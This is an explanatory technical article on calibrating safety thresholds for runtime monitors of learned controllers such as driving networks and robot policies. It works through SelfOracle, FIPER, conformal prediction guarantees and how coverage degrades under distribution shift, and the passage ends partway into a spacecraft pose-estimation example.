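# How far safety thresholds set from data hold for learned controllers in new conditions

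## How a safety threshold is set from data

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs control a physical process or machine, such as a network that turns camera images into steering angles, a program that doses insulin, or a model that turns images into robot arm movements. In robotics, such a controller is usually called a policy. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, so engineers cannot read them to predict where it will fail. Instead, they commonly record the system at work, compute some quantity from the recordings, and choose a safety threshold, a value beyond which the system must raise an alarm, refuse an action or count as unsafe. The recorded cases used to set the threshold are the calibration data, which should be kept separate from the data used to train the model.

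The controller of a car that steers by camera can be a neural network like NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which takes an image from the front camera and outputs a steering angle. It is trained to copy the angles a human driver chose. One complete run, from the start to success or failure, is called a rollout. The car may also have a monitor, which computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. The score should rise with danger, error or unfamiliarity. A safety filter, also called a shield, can replace or block the controller's command.

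*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) describes a safety system for a car in the Udacity driving simulator. The system scores how unfamiliar the camera image looks. From a score of 0.05, it warns the driver if the score doesn't fall after a brief wait. From 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands control to the driver. Other filters predict the outcome of a command before it is carried out. The one in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects a command if the predicted outcome lies outside a region of admissible states.

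### Where a threshold can sit

Some thresholds are bounds on perception error. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied a network that draws a lane map from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure when the matched lanes were, on average, more than 0.5 m from the real ones. For a second network, which plans the car's path, one failure criterion was a path averaging more than 2 m from the human driver's over the next three seconds. These bounds are conventions, and the choice of bound greatly affects the failure rate. The mean lane error across the 4,439 test frames was 0.50 m, and raising the bound from 0.3 m to 0.75 m cut the share of failing frames from 80% to 14%.

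An alarm level, by contrast, is a value of the monitor's score, which may have no physical unit, as with the 0.05 above.

Other thresholds are margins before a physical limit, which leave room to act early enough to help. Advani and colleagues also flagged any planned path that came within 1 m of another road user, which happened in about 13% of frames. A margin can also be measured in time, as in the driving-school rule of staying two seconds behind the car in front.

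A single car can use all of these thresholds at once. The perception bound or the margin defines what counts as harm, and engineers use the alarm level to predict that harm. They can therefore tune an alarm level carefully against a bound that somebody chose because it was a round number.

### Choosing the number

The method that takes the least work is expert judgement. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, turned the two-second rule into a monitor that raises an alarm when another road user overlaps the area the car could reach within two seconds. They tried it on 100 paths planned by a driving model, 9 of which human annotators had labelled unsafe. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones. No one could have predicted these rates from the two-second rule alone, so they had to be measured.

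To set a threshold as an empirical quantile, an engineer collects scores from runs that went well, sorts them, and puts the threshold where, say, 95% of them fall below it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, does this with a monitor that adds up how much a robot policy's planned movements change from one step to the next, on the assumption that a policy that keeps changing its plan is in trouble. The threshold is the 95th percentile of that total over 50 successful rollouts in simulation, or 10 on a real robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) follows the same principle but requires the score to stay above the threshold for several consecutive frames, so that a single noisy frame does not stop the robot. The share of new cases that stay within the threshold is the coverage rate. Conformal prediction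 is a way of choosing which of the sorted scores to use as the threshold so that this rate has a proven lower bound.

The quantile is computed only from successful runs, so it can control how often successful runs trigger an alarm but not how often failed runs go undetected. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would also require data from failed runs.

An engineer can also fit a distribution to the same scores by assuming a family of curves, finding the curve in it that best matches the scores, and reading the threshold off that curve. This helps far out in the tail, where there are few or no recorded scores, but the threshold there depends largely on the assumed shape.

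With labelled examples of both safe and dangerous cases, an engineer can instead try every candidate threshold and keep the one that maximises some measure of accuracy. A common choice is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

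Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, offer an F1-optimal threshold alongside a conformal one. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between the current image and a set of reference images, computed from these lists. In one example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so it crosses the threshold in the last frame, where the gripper holds the object. For their novelty monitors, Advani and colleagues instead maximise Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous cases caught minus the share of safe cases flagged.

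In practice, people mix these methods. Hussain and colleagues used a fitted distribution, but they chose a 5% target false alarm rate after trying several, because at 1% the monitor caught almost nothing. They set their highest level, 0.069, by observing where the crashes happened.

### False alarms against misses

The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that do not. For a given score, raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so reducing both requires a better score.

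The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a car, a miss can mean a fatal crash, while a false alarm seems only to annoy a passenger, which argues for a low threshold and many alarms. But false alarms can do far more harm than their nominal rate suggests. *RESCUE* (2026) studies robot policies whose monitor stops a run and restarts it. From how often the robot fails, how long runs last and when the alarms come, it derives a break-even false alarm rate, above which the robot would do better without the monitor. For a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but the break-even rate was 1.01%. The engineers had set a nominal rate of 5%, and the actual rate on held-out runs was 7.25%. For another policy, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The customary 5% was too high for this job, though it might suit a machine whose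 failures break something.

The choice of threshold also affects how early a warning comes, because a score that climbs gradually passes a low threshold sooner than a high one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold and finds that those with a bound on false alarms are higher, raise far fewer false alarms, and give warnings much later, often when the failure is already under way. A late warning may be acceptable for a robot arm, but a car at speed needs a few seconds to brake.

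### SelfOracle

SelfOracle, a driving monitor introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the whole procedure. It is designed to predict crashes and departures from the road without using any examples of them. Its score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained only on normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy.

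The recordings, 124,638 images in all, came from a person driving laps of three tracks in the Udacity simulator. The method fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the autoencoder's errors on these images. The justification is that a sum of squared pixel errors is roughly Gamma if each pixel's error is roughly normal. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in the version published under the same title, also explain why they do not simply count the errors above a threshold. Large errors are rare in normal driving, so there may be no recorded errors above a high enough threshold, and a direct count would then put the false alarm rate at zero. The fit uses errors on the same images that trained the autoencoder, so the calibration data were not separate.

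For the DAVE-2 data and one type of autoencoder, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a scale of 392. The mean error is then 15 × 392 = 5,880. For a 1% false alarm rate the threshold is the point with 99% of the curve below it:

$$\theta = F^{-1}(0.99) = 25.446 \times 392 \approx 9{,}975$$

Here 25.446 is the 99th percentile of a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and scale 1. A 5% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at about 8,580, and a 0.1% rate at about 11,700. Stocco and colleagues (2019) do not give a value for the threshold, and their notation is inconsistent, because 392 is a rate in the density formula but a scale in the fitting formula. The calculation above uses it as a scale. Using it as a rate would give a threshold of about 0.065, which is closer to the error values in DeepGuard. In both cases the threshold is 1.7 times the mean error.

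While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the last few errors to smooth out single odd frames, then compares the average with the threshold. The test consisted of 72 simulations with three steering networks, in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. The recordings were split into windows of about three seconds, and an alarm counted as a detection only if it came more than four seconds before the crash or road departure. The results for the two best autoencoders follow, with values of J calculated from the published rates.

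| Autoencoder and target false alarm rate | Dangerous windows caught (of 526) | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, altered conditions | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, 5% | 405 | 4.6% | 11.9% | 0.414 | 0.651 |
| Variational, 1% | 294 | 0.2% | 5.2% | 0.409 | 0.507 |
| Single-layer, 5% | 381 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 0.422 | 0.618 |
| Single-layer, 1% | 314 | 0.2% | 5.3% | 0.437 | 0.544 |

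On the fitted curve, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by about a sixth. For the variational autoencoder, that change nearly doubled the misses, from 121 to 232. The main result, 77% of misbehaviours predicted, was obtained at the 5% setting. The introduction of the 2019 version reports this result with a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, which the detailed results do not support. The introduction of the 2020 version no longer gives the 1% figure.

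In the single-layer rows, the "optimal" setting also depends on the measure. On the same data, F1 is higher at the 1% setting and Youden's J is higher at the 5% setting. J compares two rates and is unaffected by how common danger is. F1 depends on the number of false alarms, which is large even at a modest false-alarm rate because safe windows far outnumber dangerous ones.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit. The 1% in SelfOracle's Gamma calculation is a share of frames. At 10 to 12 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm about every nine seconds, although smoothing and the similarity of neighbouring frames make actual alarms rarer and more bunched. The 5% in Agia's work is the chance of any false alarm during an entire successful rollout, which is a much stricter limit than SelfOracle's 1%.

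Most driving monitors developed after SelfOracle check the controller itself rather than the camera image. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) uses the disagreement among several networks. Advani and colleagues use the network's internal activity and planned path, while Yu and colleagues check whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. In a test on 100 planned paths, 9 of them unsafe, SelfOracle's single-layer version flagged 3 of the unsafe paths and raised 16 false alarms. The best reasoning monitor flagged 7 and raised 18 false alarms.

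### From the data to the road

Suppose the alarm level is 9,975 and the car leaves the test track. The argument for trusting that level is roughly as follows. In recorded normal driving, about one frame in a hundred scored above the level. So on the road, about one normal frame in a hundred will also score above it, and so will dangerous situations. The car can therefore safely steer itself while the score stays below the level. Each of these two inferences requires assumptions that the calibration data alone do not establish, and the full argument has four premises.

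1. The calibration scores are a fair sample of the scores met in use. Laps of three simulated tracks in good weather have to stand in for every road and every kind of weather in the car's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A difference between the conditions behind the calibration data and those met in use is a distribution shift.

2. There are enough of them. A threshold for rare events rests on the few highest scores. With ten rollouts, the 95th percentile depends on the top one or two. A hundred thousand video frames sound like plenty, but neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other.

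3. The score tracks harm. Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image looks. A freshly painted bridge can look strange and be harmless, while a stationary lorry on a familiar road can look ordinary enough and be deadly.

4. Putting the controller and the threshold to use does not change the conditions met. A person drove SelfOracle's calibration laps. A network that drifts towards the verge will see views of the road that the person never produced, and a filter that brakes on an alarm changes what the camera sees next and what the driver behind does.

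## What a threshold guarantees while conditions stay the same

Suppose the calibration scores are a fair sample of the scores the car will produce in use, because it will drive the same kinds of road, in the same weather and traffic, and in the same proportions as in the recordings. An engineer can then prove a guarantee for the threshold without fitting a curve to the scores or knowing anything about the network. The proof works for any number of calibration cases, even one. However, the guarantee holds only on average, and that average is taken over more things than a reader might expect from the phrase "95% guaranteed".

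### Exchangeability

The precise version of "a fair sample" is exchangeability. A list of random values is exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Formally, for every permutation $\sigma$,

$$(S_1,\dots,S_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (S_{\sigma(1)},\dots,S_{\sigma(n+1)})$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Here $S_1$ to $S_n$ are the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ is the score of the next case in use. If someone shuffled all $n+1$ scores, the values would give no clue as to which one came from the new case.

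Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of drawing without replacement from a finite set. Each draw changes what is left, but a high value is as likely at one position in the sequence as at any other. A lens that gets dirtier from week to week breaks exchangeability, because later scores tend to be higher.

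### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold for an allowed exceedance rate $a$, say 5%, in three steps.

1. Fix the score, including any network inside it, using the training data alone.
2. Compute the scores of the $n$ calibration cases and sort them: $S_{(1)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$.
3. Put the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, $S_{(k)}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$. If $k$ is greater than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

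For the proof, slot the new score into the sorted list. It can land in any of $n+1$ places, from below all the calibration scores to above them all. Leaving ties aside, exchangeability makes each place equally likely. The new score is within the threshold exactly when it lands in one of the lowest $k$ places, so

$$P(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-a.$$

Rounding up adds less than one place, so without ties the coverage rate is also below $1-a+\frac{1}{n+1}$. Ties can only raise the rate. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, whereas SelfOracle's Gamma curve gives the right rate only if the errors follow it.

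The "+1" matters in small samples. With 20 scores, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest, which gives 20/21, or 95.2%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use the uncorrected percentile in *Robot-WATCHDOG* for a monitor that tracks the objects a robot handles, so they call their error level approximate.

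The calibration cases must also play no part in building the score. SelfOracle broke this rule by fitting its threshold to an autoencoder's errors on its own training images. These errors tend to be lower than errors on new images, so the threshold comes out too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a subtler version of this mistake as an exercise, in which an engineer loses the guarantee by comparing two finished models on the calibration data and keeping the one with the smaller error.

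### One reference frame

Suppose an engineer has a single reference frame, with a score of 0.41, and sets the threshold at that score. With $n = 1$, the rule gives $k = \lceil 2(1-a) \rceil$, which is 1 only if $a$ is at least one half. The guaranteed coverage rate is 50%, because two frames from the same source are equally likely to have the higher score. Guaranteeing a higher rate requires an infinite threshold.

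Adding a safety margin to a threshold set from one frame does not raise the guarantee above 50%. Doubling the reference score is surely safer for most real scores, but that judgement depends on how widely scores spread, and one frame contains no information about spread. If the possible scores were 1, 10, 100 and so on through a great many powers of ten, all equally likely, the next score would still exceed the doubled threshold nearly half the time. With wider gaps between the possible scores, the same would be true of any other rule that sets a finite threshold from one score. An engineer who promises more than 50% from one frame is relying on an assumption about the scores and should state it.

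A threshold set at the largest of $n$ calibration scores has a guaranteed coverage rate of $n/(n+1)$. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 cases, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest score. With 100 cases, the 95% threshold is the 96th smallest score and the 90% threshold is the 91st. A finite threshold set from Agia's 10 rollouts on a real robot has a distribution-free guarantee of at most 10/11, about 91%.

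### The calibration set in hand

The probability in the proof averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. In practice an engineer draws one calibration set and keeps the threshold set from it. That threshold's own coverage rate may be higher or lower than the guaranteed rate.

If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the distribution of this actual coverage rate $C$ has an exact form. $C$ is below some level $t$ exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores come from the lowest share $t$ of the distribution. Each score does so with probability $t$, so the chance is a binomial tail, which is another way of writing

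$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

For the single reference frame, the actual coverage rate follows a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is flat from 0 to 1, so the rate is as likely to be near 3% as near 97%. The guaranteed 50% is the average over all the reference frames that could have been drawn.

With 100 cases and $a = 0.1$, the distribution of coverage is Beta(91, 10). Its mean is 90.1% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration set in 18 gives a threshold that covers less than 85% of new cases. For 30 cases at the same target, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) puts the chance of coverage below 85% at about 15%, and below 80% at about 4%. The spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

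The table applies these formulas to a 95% target.

| Calibration cases | Highest finite guarantee | Threshold for 95% | Chance that it covers less than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none | – |
| 10 | 90.9% | none | – |
| 19 | 95.0% | largest score | 13.5% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 49th smallest | 3.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96th smallest | 2.4% |

An engineer may want to be confident in the specific threshold installed in the car. If that threshold is the largest of $n$ calibration scores, its true coverage is below 95% only when all $n$ scores come from the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^n$. This probability is 38% for 19 cases, 5.1% for 58 and 4.8% for 59. Being 95% confident of 95% coverage therefore takes 59 cases, about three times the 19 needed for 95% coverage on average.

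Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the general form of this calculation to set safety margins for teams of robots. They choose the lowest rank for which the probability of drawing a calibration set whose threshold covers less than $1-a$ of new cases is at most $d$. Such a rank exists only if $(1-a)^n \le d$. For 100 cases, with both $a$ and $d$ at 5%, the threshold is the 99th smallest score, where the average guarantee would have allowed the 96th. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does the reverse calculation, using the inverse of the Beta distribution to find how many calibration cases to collect. Samuel Wilks published on tolerance regions, which rest on the same idea, in 1941, decades before split conformal prediction appeared in 2002.

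This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. If we shuffle a fixed set of 101 runs, calibrate on 100 and test on the last, the average guarantee holds. But the 100 calibration runs determine which run is left, so the coverage for that calibration set is either 0% or 100%.

Checking a threshold on a limited number of new cases adds more noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the coverage measured on a finite test set follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which reflects chance variation in both the calibration set and the test set. With 100 calibration cases, 100 test cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 86% would not be unusual. By the same reasoning, the 7.25% false alarm rate that *RESCUE* measured against a nominal 5% does not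 on its own prove that conditions had changed.

### Ninety per cent by day and by night

Suppose a car does 90% of its driving by day and 10% by night, both in the calibration data and in use. One threshold covers 99% of the day cases and 9% of the night cases. Overall it covers

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.90.$$

Exchangeability holds and the 90% guarantee is intact, but the threshold is nearly worthless at night, when it covers only 9% of cases. Somebody who uses the car only to drive home from night shifts therefore gets 9% coverage. If the threshold is an alarm level, 91% of safe night cases trigger a false alarm. It is worse if the threshold is an error bound that a path planner relies on, because in 91% of night cases the car is then further from its estimated position than the planner allows for.

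Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage, and coverage under a stated condition conditional coverage. Ideally, coverage would be 90% at every light level and fog density, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Their result applies when conditions vary continuously, so that no exact condition has a positive probability of recurring. If a method then guarantees coverage of at least $1-a$ under every condition, whatever the distribution, its threshold under every condition is infinite with probability at least $1-a$. The engineer could do as well by ignoring the data and randomly switching the monitor off with probability $1-a$, and otherwise raising an alarm at everything.

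The proof compares the real world with an imagined one that is almost identical. In the imagined world, one exact condition, say the sun 11.37 degrees above the horizon, occurs together with an enormous score with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. A calibration set of $n$ cases includes this combination with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, so the data almost never reveal which world they came from. The threshold at that sun angle must cover the enormous score with probability at least $1-a$ in the imagined world, and therefore with probability at least $1-a-n\varepsilon$ in the real one. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and the score arbitrarily large, the threshold must be infinite with probability at least $1-a$. This is true even if the real scores vary smoothly with the sun's height, because a finite sample cannot rule out such a rare spike.

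Weaker guarantees are possible but require more data. With a short list of groups, such as day and night, the engineer can run the conformal rule separately in each group and get the full guarantee in each. In a more general form, called Mondrian conformal prediction, the groups can also depend on the outcome of a case. But every group needs its own calibration cases, and the engineer has to define the groups without looking at the calibration scores. If 10 of 100 cases are from the night, the night threshold can guarantee at most 91%. Four kinds of light, four of weather and three of road make 48 groups, and a 95% guarantee in each takes at least 912 cases, evenly spread.

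An engineer who does not know which groups matter can protect all groups above a certain size by raising the overall coverage target. A target of 99% overall covers at least 90% of every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. If night made up a tenth of the cases and every exceedance fell at night, the exceedance rate there would be at most 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. This crude approach needs at least 99 calibration cases and probably a much higher threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound suggesting that no distribution-free method with the same guarantee can do much better.

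A threshold with only a marginal guarantee can still be equally reliable across conditions, for example when night scores are distributed like day scores. The marginal guarantee does not establish whether this is so, which is why *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues for measuring how close a given method comes to conditional coverage.

### From frames to whole rollouts

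A robot's monitor computes a score many times a second. The steps within a rollout are not exchangeable, because neighbouring scores are alike and scores at the start of a task are often lower than those in the middle. The usual remedy is to reduce each rollout to one number, so that only the rollouts have to be exchangeable with one another. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for a two-armed robot that handles cables in data centres. It smooths the score over the last 50 samples and keeps the highest value in each rollout.

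If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, the rank argument applies unchanged. A new run raises an alarm at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the bound is on the chance of any false alarm during the whole run. However, $n$ now counts rollouts, so 50 rollouts of 500 steps provide only 50 cases. Cherenson and Panagou compute one score per mission for each class of robot, because robots working together affect one another's errors. If one robot in five may miss its requirement, that score would be the second-largest of the five errors.

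A constant threshold has to be high enough for the noisiest phase of the task. Suppose the score of a successful run averages 2 while the arm is waiting and 10 while it is grasping, and rarely strays more than 3 from either. A constant threshold would sit near 13, and a score of 8 in the waiting phase would pass unnoticed although it is far out of line. A time-varying band solves this by following the typical course of the score. FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, builds one as follows. It splits the calibration rollouts into two sets and uses one set to compute the mean score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$. For each rollout $i$ in the other set, it finds the largest deviation from that mean,

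$$R_i = \max_t \left| \frac{\eta_i(t) - \mu(t)}{s(t)} \right|,$$

where $\eta_i(t)$ is the rollout's score and $s(t)$ is a chosen function that makes the band wider or narrower at different times. The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu(t) + q\,s(t)$, where $q$ is a high quantile of the $R_i$. Each rollout again contributes one number, so with the corrected quantile the rank argument still holds. In the example, the band would sit at 5 during waiting and 13 during grasping.

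Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores at each step, rather than of each run's maximum score, limits the false alarm rate at each step but not over the whole run. If a successful run had 20 independent steps, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Real steps depend on one another, so the true figure is lower, but it is not guaranteed to stay within 5%.

### FIPER and the missing half of the guarantee

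FIPER checks for two signs of trouble, an unfamiliar camera view and uncertainty about how to move. For the first, it compares the output of a network with fixed random weights to that of a second network trained to match it on successful runs. The outputs are similar on familiar inputs and differ on new ones. For the second, FIPER samples a batch of possible movements from the policy, sorts them into cells of space, and computes the entropy, which is low when the movements cluster in a few cells and high when they scatter. If a robot could equally well go left or right around an obstacle, the movements form two tight clusters, so the entropy stays fairly low. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Because every alarm requires the entropy total to exceed its threshold, the combined false alarm rate cannot exceed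 the bound for that score alone.

The resulting proposition in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* is that, for a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts,

$$P(\text{alarm at any step}) \le a.$$

The tests covered three simulated and two real tasks, with results averaged over values of $a$ from 1% to 10%.

| Threshold | Covered by the proposition | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm in caught failures (share of maximum run length) |
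|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying band | yes | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Constant, from run maxima | yes | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Separate threshold at each step | no | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The average allowed rate was 5.5%, so even the thresholds with a guarantee flagged two to three times as many successful runs as the bound permits. The experiments did not meet the proposition's conditions, so this does not refute it. The tests deliberately included altered objects and starting positions, and the familiarity score was trained and calibrated on the same rollouts. There were also too few rollouts. With the 10 available for each real task, a constant conformal threshold is finite only at $a = 10\%$, and the band has even fewer because it uses some to compute the mean. FIPER's main results come from the separate thresholds at each step, which have no run-level guarantee.

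Even with unlimited data, the proposition would not bound how many failures are missed, because a failed run is not exchangeable with a set of successful ones. For example, Ward and colleagues include a score made of random numbers as a baseline. Calibrated on successful runs at $a = 5\%$, this score would satisfy the false alarm guarantee. But it would miss about 95% of failures if they last about as long as successes, because its numbers are unrelated to what the robot is doing.

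An engineer with $m$ recorded failures can also bound misses by setting the threshold just below the lowest of the failures' maximum scores. By the same rank argument, a new failure from the same distribution then goes undetected with probability at most $1/(m+1)$, which is 5% for 19 failures. This threshold may well be lower than the one set from the successful runs. If so, no single threshold provides both guarantees, and the engineer needs a better score or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

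FIPER uses no failure data because causing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because the ways to fail are too varied to collect. This variety would also weaken a bound on missed failures. For example, a bound set from nineteen dropped cups would apply to the next dropped cup, but not to a new kind of failure, such as the arm knocking over a kettle.

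## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change

The rank argument requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. A car that moves from simulated tracks to a real road in November breaks that requirement, and the argument then gives no coverage rate. We can still say exactly what determines the new rate and prove a limit on how far it falls. Two studies from November 2026 measured the drop in coverage for programs that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from camera images, and it was often very large.

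### What can change

Appearance changes when the same scene produces a different image. For example, a low sun alters nearly every pixel in the image of a familiar road, although the road is the same. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) lists lighting, blur and surface texture among its examples.

Physical dynamics change when the same action has a different result. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at 20 m/s needs about 29 m to brake to a stop. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 204 m. A following distance calibrated on dry roads is far too short on black ice, which can look just like wet tarmac.

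The task changes when people use the same machine for a different job. If engineers set a gripper's force limit from runs with tennis balls, the limit may be useless for packing eggs.

Conditions change when a controller serves individuals it was not trained on. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each policy on a single patient from its group, such as children with type 1 diabetes, using eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. The requirements were glucose within the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average for the training patients, but none did for unseen patients, where those seven had 74–78% of the time in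 range and a risk index of 5.7–6.6. Training runs lasted one simulated day and tests lasted seven, so the patients were not the only change.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify changes more finely, by which part of the interaction between policy and environment has changed. One easily overlooked category includes rounding a network's numbers to fit it on a smaller chip, which may change its actions even though nobody retrained it and the world stayed the same. In the benchmarks and small simulated experiments they examined, no method did best under every kind of change. Anyone who claims that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" therefore needs to specify which kind of shift they mean.

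### The new coverage rate

Let $P$ be the distribution of scores in the old conditions and $Q$ their distribution in the new ones. With an installed threshold $\tau$, the new coverage rate is

$$F_Q(\tau) = Q(S \le \tau),$$

the share of new scores at or below the old threshold. Fog, ice and new patients can affect coverage only by changing this share, as Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out for shifts in general.

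Suppose the old scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the 95% threshold is 1.645. If the new conditions raise the mean by 1, a score exceeds the threshold when a standard normal variable exceeds 0.645, which happens 26% of the time instead of 5%. If they raise the mean by 2, the rate is 64%. If they leave the mean unchanged but double the standard deviation, the rate is 21%.

To bound the loss for any shape of distribution, we need a measure of how different $P$ and $Q$ are. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of scores:

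$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives the proof in three steps. Here $\hat\tau$ is the threshold that a random calibration set produces, and we assume the new case is independent of that set.

1. In the old conditions, the rank argument gives $\mathbb{E}[F_P(\hat\tau)] \ge 1-a$, where the average is over calibration sets and $a$ is the allowed exceedance rate.
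2. For any fixed $q$, the scores of at most $q$ form one of the sets $A$ in the definition. So $F_Q(q) \ge F_P(q) - d_{TV}(P,Q)$. This holds for every $q$, including whichever threshold the calibration set happens to produce.
3. Averaging over calibration sets gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_Q(\hat\tau)] \ge 1 - a - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

Coverage can therefore fall below its target by at most the total variation distance. If the distance is all we know, we can't tighten this bound, because the change might move exactly that much probability from just below the threshold to just above it. Most changes reduce coverage by less. In the normal example the distances are 0.38 and 0.68, so the bound allows coverage to drop to 57% and 27%, while actual coverage is 74% and 36%.

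Step 2 uses only sets of the form "scores of at most $q$", so the proof also works with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves and never exceeds the total variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) builds its coverage bounds on distances of this kind. The resulting bound can be much tighter. If a software update rounds standard normal scores to two decimal places, the total variation distance between old and new scores is 1, because the rounded values had probability zero before, and the total variation bound gives no guarantee. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only about 0.002, so coverage can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

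Neither bound is much use for certifying a particular car, because both distances depend on scores from conditions the engineer has not yet recorded. Correia and Louizos say that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two densities, and Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. An engineer who has enough scores from the new conditions can count how many exceed the threshold instead of using a bound.

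The bound shows that the distribution of scores has to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that computing scores from data can't increase the total variation distance between two distributions, though it can greatly reduce it. Even when two sets of images are obviously different, coverage will still hold if the network makes errors of the same size on both.

### A satellite under real light

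A spacecraft that approaches a dead satellite to repair or remove it must know the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. There are very few labelled photographs from orbit, so engineers train pose estimators on synthetic images. The SPEED+ dataset lets engineers test how well this works on the ground, with about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real photographs of a mock-up. Of the photographs, 6,740 show the mock-up in diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 show it under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. The distances to the satellite have similar distributions in all three sets, so the sets differ mostly in appearance. The synthetic images come from a fast renderer that misses much of the glare, hard shadow and pixel saturation of real photographs. The estimators do not steer the spacecraft,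 but a docking controller would act on their output.

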